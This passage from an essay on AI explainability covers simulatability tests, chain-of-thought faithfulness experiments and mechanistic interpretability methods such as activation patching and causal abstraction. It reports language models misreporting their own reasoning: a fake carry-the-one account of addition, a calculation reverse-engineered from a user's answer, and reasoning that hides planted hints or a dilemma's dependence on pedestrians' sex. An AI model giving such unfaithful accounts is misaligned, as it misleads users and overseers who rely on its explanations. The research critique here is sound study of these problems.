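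The test also measures something narrower than causal understanding. Zhang and colleagues picked images for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations, so a participant could succeed by choosing the heatmap that best covered the animal. Success shows that participants could read the heatmap as the researchers intended, but not that they knew what would have changed the classifier's output. The researchers also acknowledge that such explanations aren't always faithful.

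### Language models as test subjects

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and small samples leave wide margins of error. Some researchers therefore give the explanations to a language model and ask it to predict the outputs of the model being explained. They also use AI predictors to score interpretability tools.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found two serious problems with ConSim, a test of this kind that Poché had helped to develop. In ConSim, a language model simulates a user by reading examples of a text classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, then predicting its outputs on new texts. The classifier is wrong on half of the new texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50 per cent.

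On several datasets, simulators scored above 70 per cent when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. They must therefore have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors without any examples of its outputs. Perhaps the same texts cause errors in both models. Adding explanations usually changed the predictions only slightly, and the quality of the explanations seemed to matter little. For example, when the classifier distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another with "scholarship" and "professor", but the simulator's average score was 71.2 per cent with both.

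ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that the simulator would have to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues then tested an explanation that only gave away the hidden name, for example by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". It beat every genuine method they compared it with, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

A simulated user can therefore ignore a useful explanation, making it look worthless, or score well with a worthless one by using it to decode the labels. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the classifier's errors, adding an explanation that only leaks the labels as a comparison, and using several language models as simulators. These steps would help, but simulators would still differ from people. For example, a language model could probably add up the eight terms of the apartment formula easily, while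 human readers were overwhelmed by them.

### When explanations help, and how much understanding is enough

Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations improved users' performance on average, though the effect seems to depend on the explanation, the task and the user's expertise. Performance can improve for reasons other than understanding, so this result doesn't show whether users learned what caused the outputs.

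The experiments that tested predictions suggest more specifically when explanations help. People learned most about the apartment model when its formula was short enough to work out in their heads. Prototypes helped when people could compare them directly with the altered case, and a conversation helped when people didn't know how to read the explanation. None of this would help if the explanation left out information needed to answer the question, as with the "bittersweet" review.

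Most users arguably don't need to predict how a model would respond to altered inputs. The study from which Truss and colleagues took the circuit-board heatmap, for example, reports that the heatmap raised the share of defects that factory inspectors found from 82 to 93 per cent. The heatmap shows inspectors where to look, and they can then examine the component themselves. It doesn't show why the model rejected the board, but knowing more about the model might not have improved their work.

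This objection seems right about the inspectors, because they can check the answer for themselves. It also suggests that having people do the job with and without the explanation, including cases where the model is wrong, is a better test than asking them whether they understand. But the objection doesn't apply to everyone. An applicant who suspects that race caused a rejection has no component to examine, and needs a true belief about the cause to contest the decision.

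## Whether a language model's own explanation reveals what caused its answer

If the bank's model is a language model, a rejected applicant can ask it why. The reply will be fluent and probably sound sensible. Whether it is true depends partly on when the model wrote it.

Each piece of text that a language model writes depends on all the text before it, so reasoning written before an answer can be one of its causes. A justification written after the answer can't have caused it and can at best accurately describe what did.

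Researchers test whether reasoning text affects a model's answer by changing the text and letting the model continue from there. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The researchers cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes, and found that its effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

Reasoning text can also cause an answer while giving a false account of it. Suppose a model writes "the income is too low" only because of the applicant's postcode, and then rejects the application because of that sentence. The sentence is a cause of the rejection, but a user who believes it will wrongly think that the applicant's income made the difference rather than the postcode.

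*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments that insert a sentence into a model's reasoning text and then check whether the model discloses its influence. One such sentence tells the model to leave Einstein out of its answer because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The paper reports that the inserted sentences affected the models' answers but the models did not disclose this.

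### How Claude added 36 and 59

The clearest example of a false justification comes from arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Two paths ran in parallel. One roughly estimated the sum as near 92, and the other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model answered 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

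When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found a different one inside the network. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own method of calculating them. If so, nothing in its training made the explanation match the method.

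The tracing captures only a fraction of the network's computation, even on short prompts, so it may have missed other steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model now. But the suggested reason for the mismatch would apply to any model that learns to explain itself from human text.

In the same research, a model wrote out its reasoning before answering. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, its text matched its internal steps, which included taking the square root of 64. When it had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, it wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign that it had. In another version, the user mentioned having got 4 by hand, and the model worked backwards from the 4 to write that the cosine was about 0.8. A user who read this would think the model had independently confirmed their answer, although it had used that answer to produce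 the calculation.

### How often models mention a planted hint

Researchers can look for such hidden influences without examining the network's internals. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023, according to Young, that hints such as an expert's supposed opinion could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning text. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that hints that had changed the answer appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text only 25 per cent of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent of the time.

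Young ran a larger version on 12 models that anyone can download, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions with and without hints. The table shows how often the reasoning text acknowledged the hint when the answer changed, as measured by two methods.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, AI judge | Acknowledged, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| You chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
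| A Stanford professor believes it is this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found it | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The rate measured by the AI judge ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a poor predictor of its rate.

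The two counts for the professor hint differ by more than 40 points on the same texts. The keyword method accepts any text that refers to what the professor said, while the AI judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A text that notes the professor's view and then argues for the same option on other grounds would pass the keyword check, but it doesn't tell the reader that the professor's view determined the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three methods on these 10,276 cases and reports a different rate for each.

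The wording of the hints seems to matter too. In Young's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model. I would not rely much on any single percentage, but even on the more generous count, the reasoning texts left out a cause of the answer in about one case in six.

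Some of those texts may have left nothing out. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to an identical input, and argues that tests of faithfulness need to allow for this. Young ran each version of a question once, so a model might have switched to the hinted option by chance. A sixth hint, which only moved the target option to the top of the list, produced 186 switches, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens. If chance produced as many of the 650 switches in the first row of the table, the hint had no influence to report in more than a quarter of those texts.

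What users can learn about the cause of an answer also depends on whether the company shows them the reasoning text. A cruder keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had acknowledged. But the prompt asked for exactly one option, so the answers may just have been too short to include most of the reasoning. Under either explanation, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

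Tests that use planted hints are becoming less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these hints change newer models' answers less often, which leaves fewer switched answers to study. This makes the models more reliable, but it doesn't show that their explanations have become more faithful.

### Whether readers can tell which sentences mattered

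Even if reasoning text affects the answer, readers have to work out which parts mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can do this. The researchers used reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school maths problems. They deleted one sentence, kept the others, and had the model generate a later "target" sentence again. If its meaning clearly changed, the deleted sentence counted as a cause of the target. The models always produced the most likely next word, so random variation couldn't cause a change.

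Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a reasoning text up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four would change the target if deleted. People also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. The best performers earned a bonus.

On average, participants chose the right sentence 29.0 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent. The highest score was 48 per cent. A background in science or engineering didn't help, and neither did spending longer on a question.

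The small advantage over guessing is probably real for these questions. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so the average for 80 people has a standard error of about 1 point. The average score, 29 per cent, is about four standard errors above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But it combines 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's texts with 20.9 per cent on Qwen's, where people's sense of what mattered led them to do worse than guessing.

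Agreement between readers wasn't a reliable guide either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, and their choice was right on 10 of these, or 40 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 42 per cent, but no whole number of correct answers out of 25 produces that figure.

The questions make these results less damning than they look. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice for the earlier sentence it depends on is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though most readers would expect the one that gives the length of a sprint. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

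The sentence about the length of a sprint fails the test because the problem also states the length. Deleting one copy doesn't change the answer while the other remains, as with the two inputs to the OR model. The language model may well have used the deleted sentence. Under Woodward's definition, the sentence would be a direct cause if deleting it changed the answer once the length was also missing from the problem, but Levy and colleagues' test doesn't include removing the length from the problem.

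Another problem asks for the price of 16 glasses when every second one is discounted. After working out that they cost $64, the model writes "Wait, is that right?" That question depended on the model's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model goes straight on to state the total cost. Most people thought the question depended on the sentence that calculates the discounted price. The opening words affected whether the model checked its work, but someone explaining why the glasses cost $64 and not $80 would be right to point to the discount.

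Levy and colleagues' test therefore measures what affects the model's next sentence, which often depends on wording. When a model is almost equally likely to write either of two sentences next, a trivial deletion can change which one it writes. This is still causation in the interventionist sense, and it matters to anyone who monitors reasoning text for problems, because an empty phrase can determine whether the model checks its work. But the 29 per cent doesn't show that readers misunderstood why the model gave its final answer. To test that, researchers could change the content of a step everywhere it appears, for example by making each sprint 70 metres, and ask people to predict the final answer.

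### More confidence, but hardly better predictions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 student volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. In the first phase, the volunteers saw the original question, GPT-4's answer to it, and the altered question. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of that answer, either as reasoning text or as a justification.

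With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

Each percentage comes from 700 predictions, so the gain amounts to about 14 more correct predictions. If the predictions are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.62 × 0.38 / 700) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points, which is larger than the gain itself. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. A comparison of the same questions with and without explanations could be more precise. But even that would count the gain as statistically significant only if the explanations had changed fewer than about 50 predictions from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Predictions by the same person also tend to go wrong together, which makes the uncertainty larger.

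Hong and Roth interpret the results more favourably. They call the gain modest but measurable, and conclude that self-explanations can help people understand a model's behaviour even if the explanations aren't faithful. The volunteers' notes partly support this. Volunteers did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the altered question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer inferred that the model would say few pupils are guaranteed lunch. But another volunteer read a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly thought it was enough to predict what the model would say about police officers.

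Hong and Roth also gave the task to AI judges, whose accuracy rose much more, by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, because the AI judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one typical comparison, the weaker judge guessed on 44 per cent of questions without explanations and 77 per cent with them, and its accuracy rose from 36 to 66 per cent. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 64 to 77 per cent, which is still a useful gain but less than half as large.

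### Why an unfaithful explanation can help prediction

Some kinds of explanation help AI judges more than others. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared language models' own explanations with input attributions put into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Three small language models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the models' answers.

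| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most important sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most important word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Reading one model's reasoning text also improved the judge's predictions of a different model's answers. Reasoning text from Llama-3-8B added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points to predictions of the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the text describing the model being predicted, so the advantage of reasoning text doesn't by itself show that it reveals how the model works.

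The judge was probably learning facts about the passage that any careful reader could have supplied. In one example, it had to predict a model's answer to "When was the Office of Eastern Medicine founded?" Without an explanation, it predicted 1890. After reading in the reasoning text that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

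Mayne and colleagues found much the same with larger models. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of people and asked, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease. AI predictors then guessed each model's answer for a similar person who differed in one or two respects. The models' own explanations reduced the predictors' errors by 11 to 37 per cent. Explanations from an unrelated model that had given the same answer provided 88 to 95 per cent of that benefit.

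Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining difference, which was small but appeared in all five model families. They take it as evidence that models have some access to information about themselves that outsiders lack. They may be right, but most of the benefit must have come from something else, because the unrelated model had no information about what happened inside the model it was explaining. For example, two competent models will both tend to treat chest pain as a sign of heart disease, so an explanation that mentions chest pain helps to predict either model's answers.

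An explanation can also describe the wrong process and still let users predict the right outputs. Someone who believes that Claude adds by carrying the 1 will correctly expect it to answer 96 to 37 + 59, because every correct method of addition gives the same sum. They understand how the answer causally depends on the two numbers and are wrong only about the steps in between.

A false explanation does more harm when it misstates which inputs made the difference. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. The pedestrians' sex had affected the choice, but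 the explanation left this out. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Across the models, between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

These misleading explanations don't seem to serve mainly to hide prejudice. When the models predicted people's incomes, for example, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed than when it stayed the same, but not when race, sex or age changed. Still, an applicant who suspects that race decided their own case can't rule that out from an average.

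If an explanation improves a reader's predictions, the reader has learned something true about how the model's outputs vary with its inputs. This is part of causal understanding, but the information may come from general knowledge that isn't specific to that model, and it may be wrong in the case the reader cares about. The applicant should therefore treat the model's explanation as a hypothesis, which the bank can test by rerunning the application with one entry changed. The bank should repeat each test several times if it uses a language model, because the answers can vary between runs.

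## How experiments inside a network establish causes

Changing one input, such as income, and rerunning a model can show that the input affected the output, but not which steps came in between. Claude said it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, which was consistent with its answer, and Anthropic discovered that this account was wrong only by looking inside the network. To find out which steps a model takes, researchers have to study its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They can read these numbers or change them, and the two methods give very different evidence about causes.

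### Reading information and testing whether the network uses it

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict information from a network's activations. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tried to recover information such as syntactic categories and sentence length from the layers of language models. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

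Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a tiny network that makes this clear. It takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes:

- P = i + j
- Q = i + j + k
- R = k
- output = Q

A probe can read i + j from P perfectly, but setting P to 100 does not change the output, because the network never uses P. The probe detects a correlation, which exists because P and i + j depend on the same inputs. In a real language model, probes for the relation between matching words in two sentences were nearly 100 per cent accurate at almost every location. Such accuracy gives little indication of where, or whether, the network uses the relation.

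Scoring a network's internal parts by importance measures their effects but doesn't show what they compute. Suppose a network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 by having one part compute 3 + 4 and another compute 5 + 2, then adding the results. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, gives both parts a score of 7. The scores are correct, but a reader can't tell from them which inputs each part combines.

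### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a part of a network matters by giving it the activations it would have had on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one part of the network.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activations with the stored ones.
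3. See how the model completes the sentence.

If changing the activations in one part of a network makes it write "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part carries something that affects the answer. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, but on the network's activations instead of its input.

Researchers patch one part after another to look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out a particular task. One much-studied circuit is in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. If a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model writes "Mary". Wang and colleagues concluded that the model finds the two names, detects which one is repeated, and predicts the other. Four components in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and later components use this signal to pick out the other name and copy it.

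On such sentences, GPT-2 Small typically considers the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3.5, and Makelov and colleagues measure a patch by how far it lowers this figure:

effect = 1 − (log ratio after the patch / log ratio before it)

The researchers patched between sentences that differed only in the order of "Mary and John". An effect of 0 per cent means no change, and 100 per cent means that the two names have become equally likely. Replacing the entire running total that layer 8 passes to the next layer had an average effect of 123.6 per cent. Replacing only the activations of layer 8's neurons had an effect of −8 per cent, so the right name became slightly more likely relative to the other. Those neurons apparently carry little of the position signal.

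Patching can also miss a cause. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that some networks have backup components that take over when a researcher disables another component. The disabled component then seems not to matter, just as switching off one input to the OR model has no effect while the other is on. To see the component's effect, the researcher also has to hold the backups fixed.

### Causal abstraction and the addition example

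A successful patch shows that a part matters but not what it computes. To test a claim about what it computes, researchers use causal abstraction, a relation in which a simple causal model predicts what happens in the network when someone changes the matching internal parts. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a network that takes three digits, x, y and z, and returns their sum. A person might add the first two digits and then the third, which gives this high-level model:

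- S = x + y
- W = z
- output = S + W

An alignment matches each variable to a location in the network, for example S to location L₁ and W to location L₂. The researcher then tests the alignment with an interchange intervention, which applies the same patch to both the high-level model and the network. For example, the input to change could be (1, 2, 3) and the input to copy from could be (4, 5, 6).

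1. In the high-level model, S would be 4 + 5 = 9 for the second input. Setting S to 9 while running the first gives 9 + 3 = 12.
2. In the network, store the activations at L₁ from a run on (4, 5, 6), and put them into L₁ during a run on (1, 2, 3).
3. Compare the outputs. If L₁ plays the role of S, the network also returns 12.

An output of 6 would mean that L₁ made no difference, and 15 would suggest that L₁ already carried the whole sum. But 12 doesn't yet confirm that L₁ carries x + y. Each digit of the second input is 3 higher than the matching digit of the first, so changing any two of them gives 12. Copying from (2, 5, 9) instead tells the possibilities apart:

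| What L₁ carries | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x only | 9 | 7 |
| y only | 9 | 9 |
| z only | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 10 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the outputs to match for every pair of inputs. Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. Larger networks have too many pairs to check, so researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the proportion of interventions on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to compare hypotheses about how GPT-2 Small adds three numbers. Under these hypotheses, the network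 may have added none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all three by a given layer.

A high-level model is useful to people because it leaves out detail. It can ignore some variables, as the formula "income − 2 × debt" ignores the two internal steps of the loan network. It can also merge several variables into one, or merge several values of the same variable. The 2023 paper illustrates merging values with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. "It pecked because the target was crimson" wrongly suggests that the bird wouldn't have pecked at scarlet. "It pecked because the target was red" is less detailed but gives a more accurate idea of which changes to the target would have stopped the bird from pecking.

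Matches in real networks are usually partial. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge how one sentence relates logically to another. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The one that got 88 per cent of the test cases right partly matched a high-level model that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. The other, a simpler network that got 46 per cent right, did not match it.

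### Neurons, features and the dispute of late 2026

Researchers also have to decide which internal parts to match with the variables. They could use neurons, the individual units in a layer, each of which produces one activation. But Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons aren't natural units for people to understand, because many respond to unrelated things. In one image classifier, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

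The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones. If so, researchers should look for features, patterns of activations that represent a property or concept, rather than study single neurons. To find features, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of them and approximately rebuilds the first network's activations from a few at a time. They can then turn a feature up or down and watch the output.

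The features a researcher finds depend partly on the autoencoder. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Features from the larger one also broke down into combinations of features from the smaller one. A researcher who explains an output by naming a feature may therefore be relying on a unit that another autoencoder would divide differently.

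In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these units seem to have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Some apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

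Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period, which could be counted as one job or several. But in 2023, the median neuron in a small Anthropic model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and counting rules alone seem unlikely to explain such a large difference.

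Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view in work for Anthropic by studying what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

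A description of what activates a neuron gives only a correlation. Shone and Dunlap tested their claims by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, and they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally stood for related concepts, so a person could interpret them, though there were many of them.

Larger models seem to make this harder. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter for any one piece of text. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested this on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each model needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model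 to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But because the largest model has far more neurons, it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest for each piece of text. Someone could understand each of those neurons and still be unable to follow how they produced an answer.

### How many explanations pass the tests

Even when researchers can read every part of a network, their tests may not single out one explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this a problem of identifiability, a term from statistics. They studied networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations and test each one.

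Their main example is a network with two inputs and two middle layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. A mechanistic explanation has to specify the steps and where in the network they happen.

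Méloux and colleagues listed the possible circuits in the network, tested each by removing everything outside it, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way of labelling the neurons in those circuits as logical operations that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

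The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The second found 159 perfect alignments, including at least one for each of the two algorithms.

The same activations can be labelled in more than one way. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. Someone who counts 1 and 2 as "on" will say the neuron computes OR, while someone who counts only 2 as "on" will say it computes AND.

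This example also suggests that some of the 45,543 explanations conflict less than one would assume from their number. The neuron carries enough information for both OR and AND, so the two labels may be different simplifications of the same mechanism. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The 159 alignments are more troubling than the labellings because they passed a causal test, while the labellings passed only a check for consistency.

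As the width of the middle layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment of the smallest possible kind, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

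These networks are tiny, and no one can list all the explanations of a language model. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large language models might behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem goes away.

Each explanation describes a way of computing XOR, so they all correctly imply that flipping either input alone would flip the output. A rejected applicant who asks which entries made the difference could therefore get the same answer from thousands of explanations. An engineer who wants to repair one step, however, needs to know which explanation is right, because they place the step in different parts of the network.

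### The patching illusion

Researchers often patch a direction, which is a weighted combination of activations, because a feature may be spread over many neurons. Makelov and colleagues found that such a patch can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use the direction. Their simplest example is a network that returns its input x:

- h₁ = x
- h₂ = 0
- h₃ = x
- output = 2 × h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The activation h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

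Suppose a researcher thinks the equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ carries x, and patches it from a run on 3 into a run on 1. Because the mixture is equal, the patch raises the sum of h₁ and h₂ from 1 to 3 by adding 1 to each. The activations become h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 1, so the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The output would also be 3 if the mixture carried x.

The patch changes the output, so the experiment is causal. But the patch works by activating h₂, which no ordinary input does. The researcher has learned what the network can do under an artificial change and may mistake this for what the network did on the original input.

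The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. Makelov and colleagues had a program search the neurons of layer 8 for the direction whose patch best reversed the model's preference between "Mary" and "John". Patching this direction had an effect of 46.7 per cent, although patching all of the layer's neurons together had an effect of −8 per cent. The researchers then removed the portion of the direction that has no connection to the output, like h₁ in the example. The effect fell to 13.5 per cent, whereas it should have changed little if the rest of the direction carried the signal.

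A direction in the running total after layer 8 passed the same check, with an effect of 140.7 per cent before the removal and 127.5 per cent after it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that this direction had a larger effect than patching the entire running total (123.6 per cent). Such a result is therefore a reason to check a direction, but it doesn't prove that the direction is an illusion.

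Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to exist in most layers of neurons between two communicating parts of a network. They admit that the distinction between real and dormant directions is artificial in the three-number example, because someone could describe the same network with different axes and make the misleading direction the real one. In an actual language model, that description would have to mix activations from separate components and would be much less natural.

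### When the alignment does the computing

Most researchers use only linear alignments, in which a variable corresponds to a weighted sum of activations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without such a restriction, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm, so a perfect match would provide no information about the network.

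However, a sufficiently powerful alignment can itself perform the computation being attributed to the network. Suppose an early layer of an XOR network only stores the two inputs, x and y. A nonlinear alignment can redescribe this pair as "x XOR y" and y without losing information. To patch from (1, 1) into (0, 1), the researcher changes the XOR value from 1 to 0 and keeps y at 1. Translated back into activations, this means x = 1 and y = 1, so the network returns 0, as the high-level model predicts. Every other patch also matches the high-level model, so the early layer gets a perfect score for computing XOR even though it only stores the inputs.

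A linear alignment can't do this, because XOR isn't a weighted sum of x and y. But some networks may store information in nonlinear ways, and researchers who allow only linear alignments would miss it. If they allow more complicated alignments, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an added assumption about how networks store information.

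### An audit of assumptions

Patching also relies on assumptions, such as that patching a direction doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu argue that interpretability researchers should have to state such assumptions, as economists do when they make causal claims, and they examined whether researchers already do.

One coder first assessed ten well-known papers. None had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of those assumptions. Five treated a good test score, such as a large patching effect, as support for a causal claim without stating what else would have to be true. Another three did so in part.

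Two coders then judged 30 papers and found no section dedicated to assumptions in any of them. This second result is almost no evidence that such sections are missing, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, and a section on assumptions would normally be in the main text. The coders agreed on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57 per cent of the time. Depending on how one resolves their disagreements, either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers gave a test score in place of a statement of assumptions.

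Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately rather than at random, and they don't offer their counts as estimates for the whole field. They recommend that researchers say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. The case for this seems strong whatever the exact counts, because a reader who knows that patching assumes no dormant pathway knows to check for one.

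### Four replies to the identifiability problem

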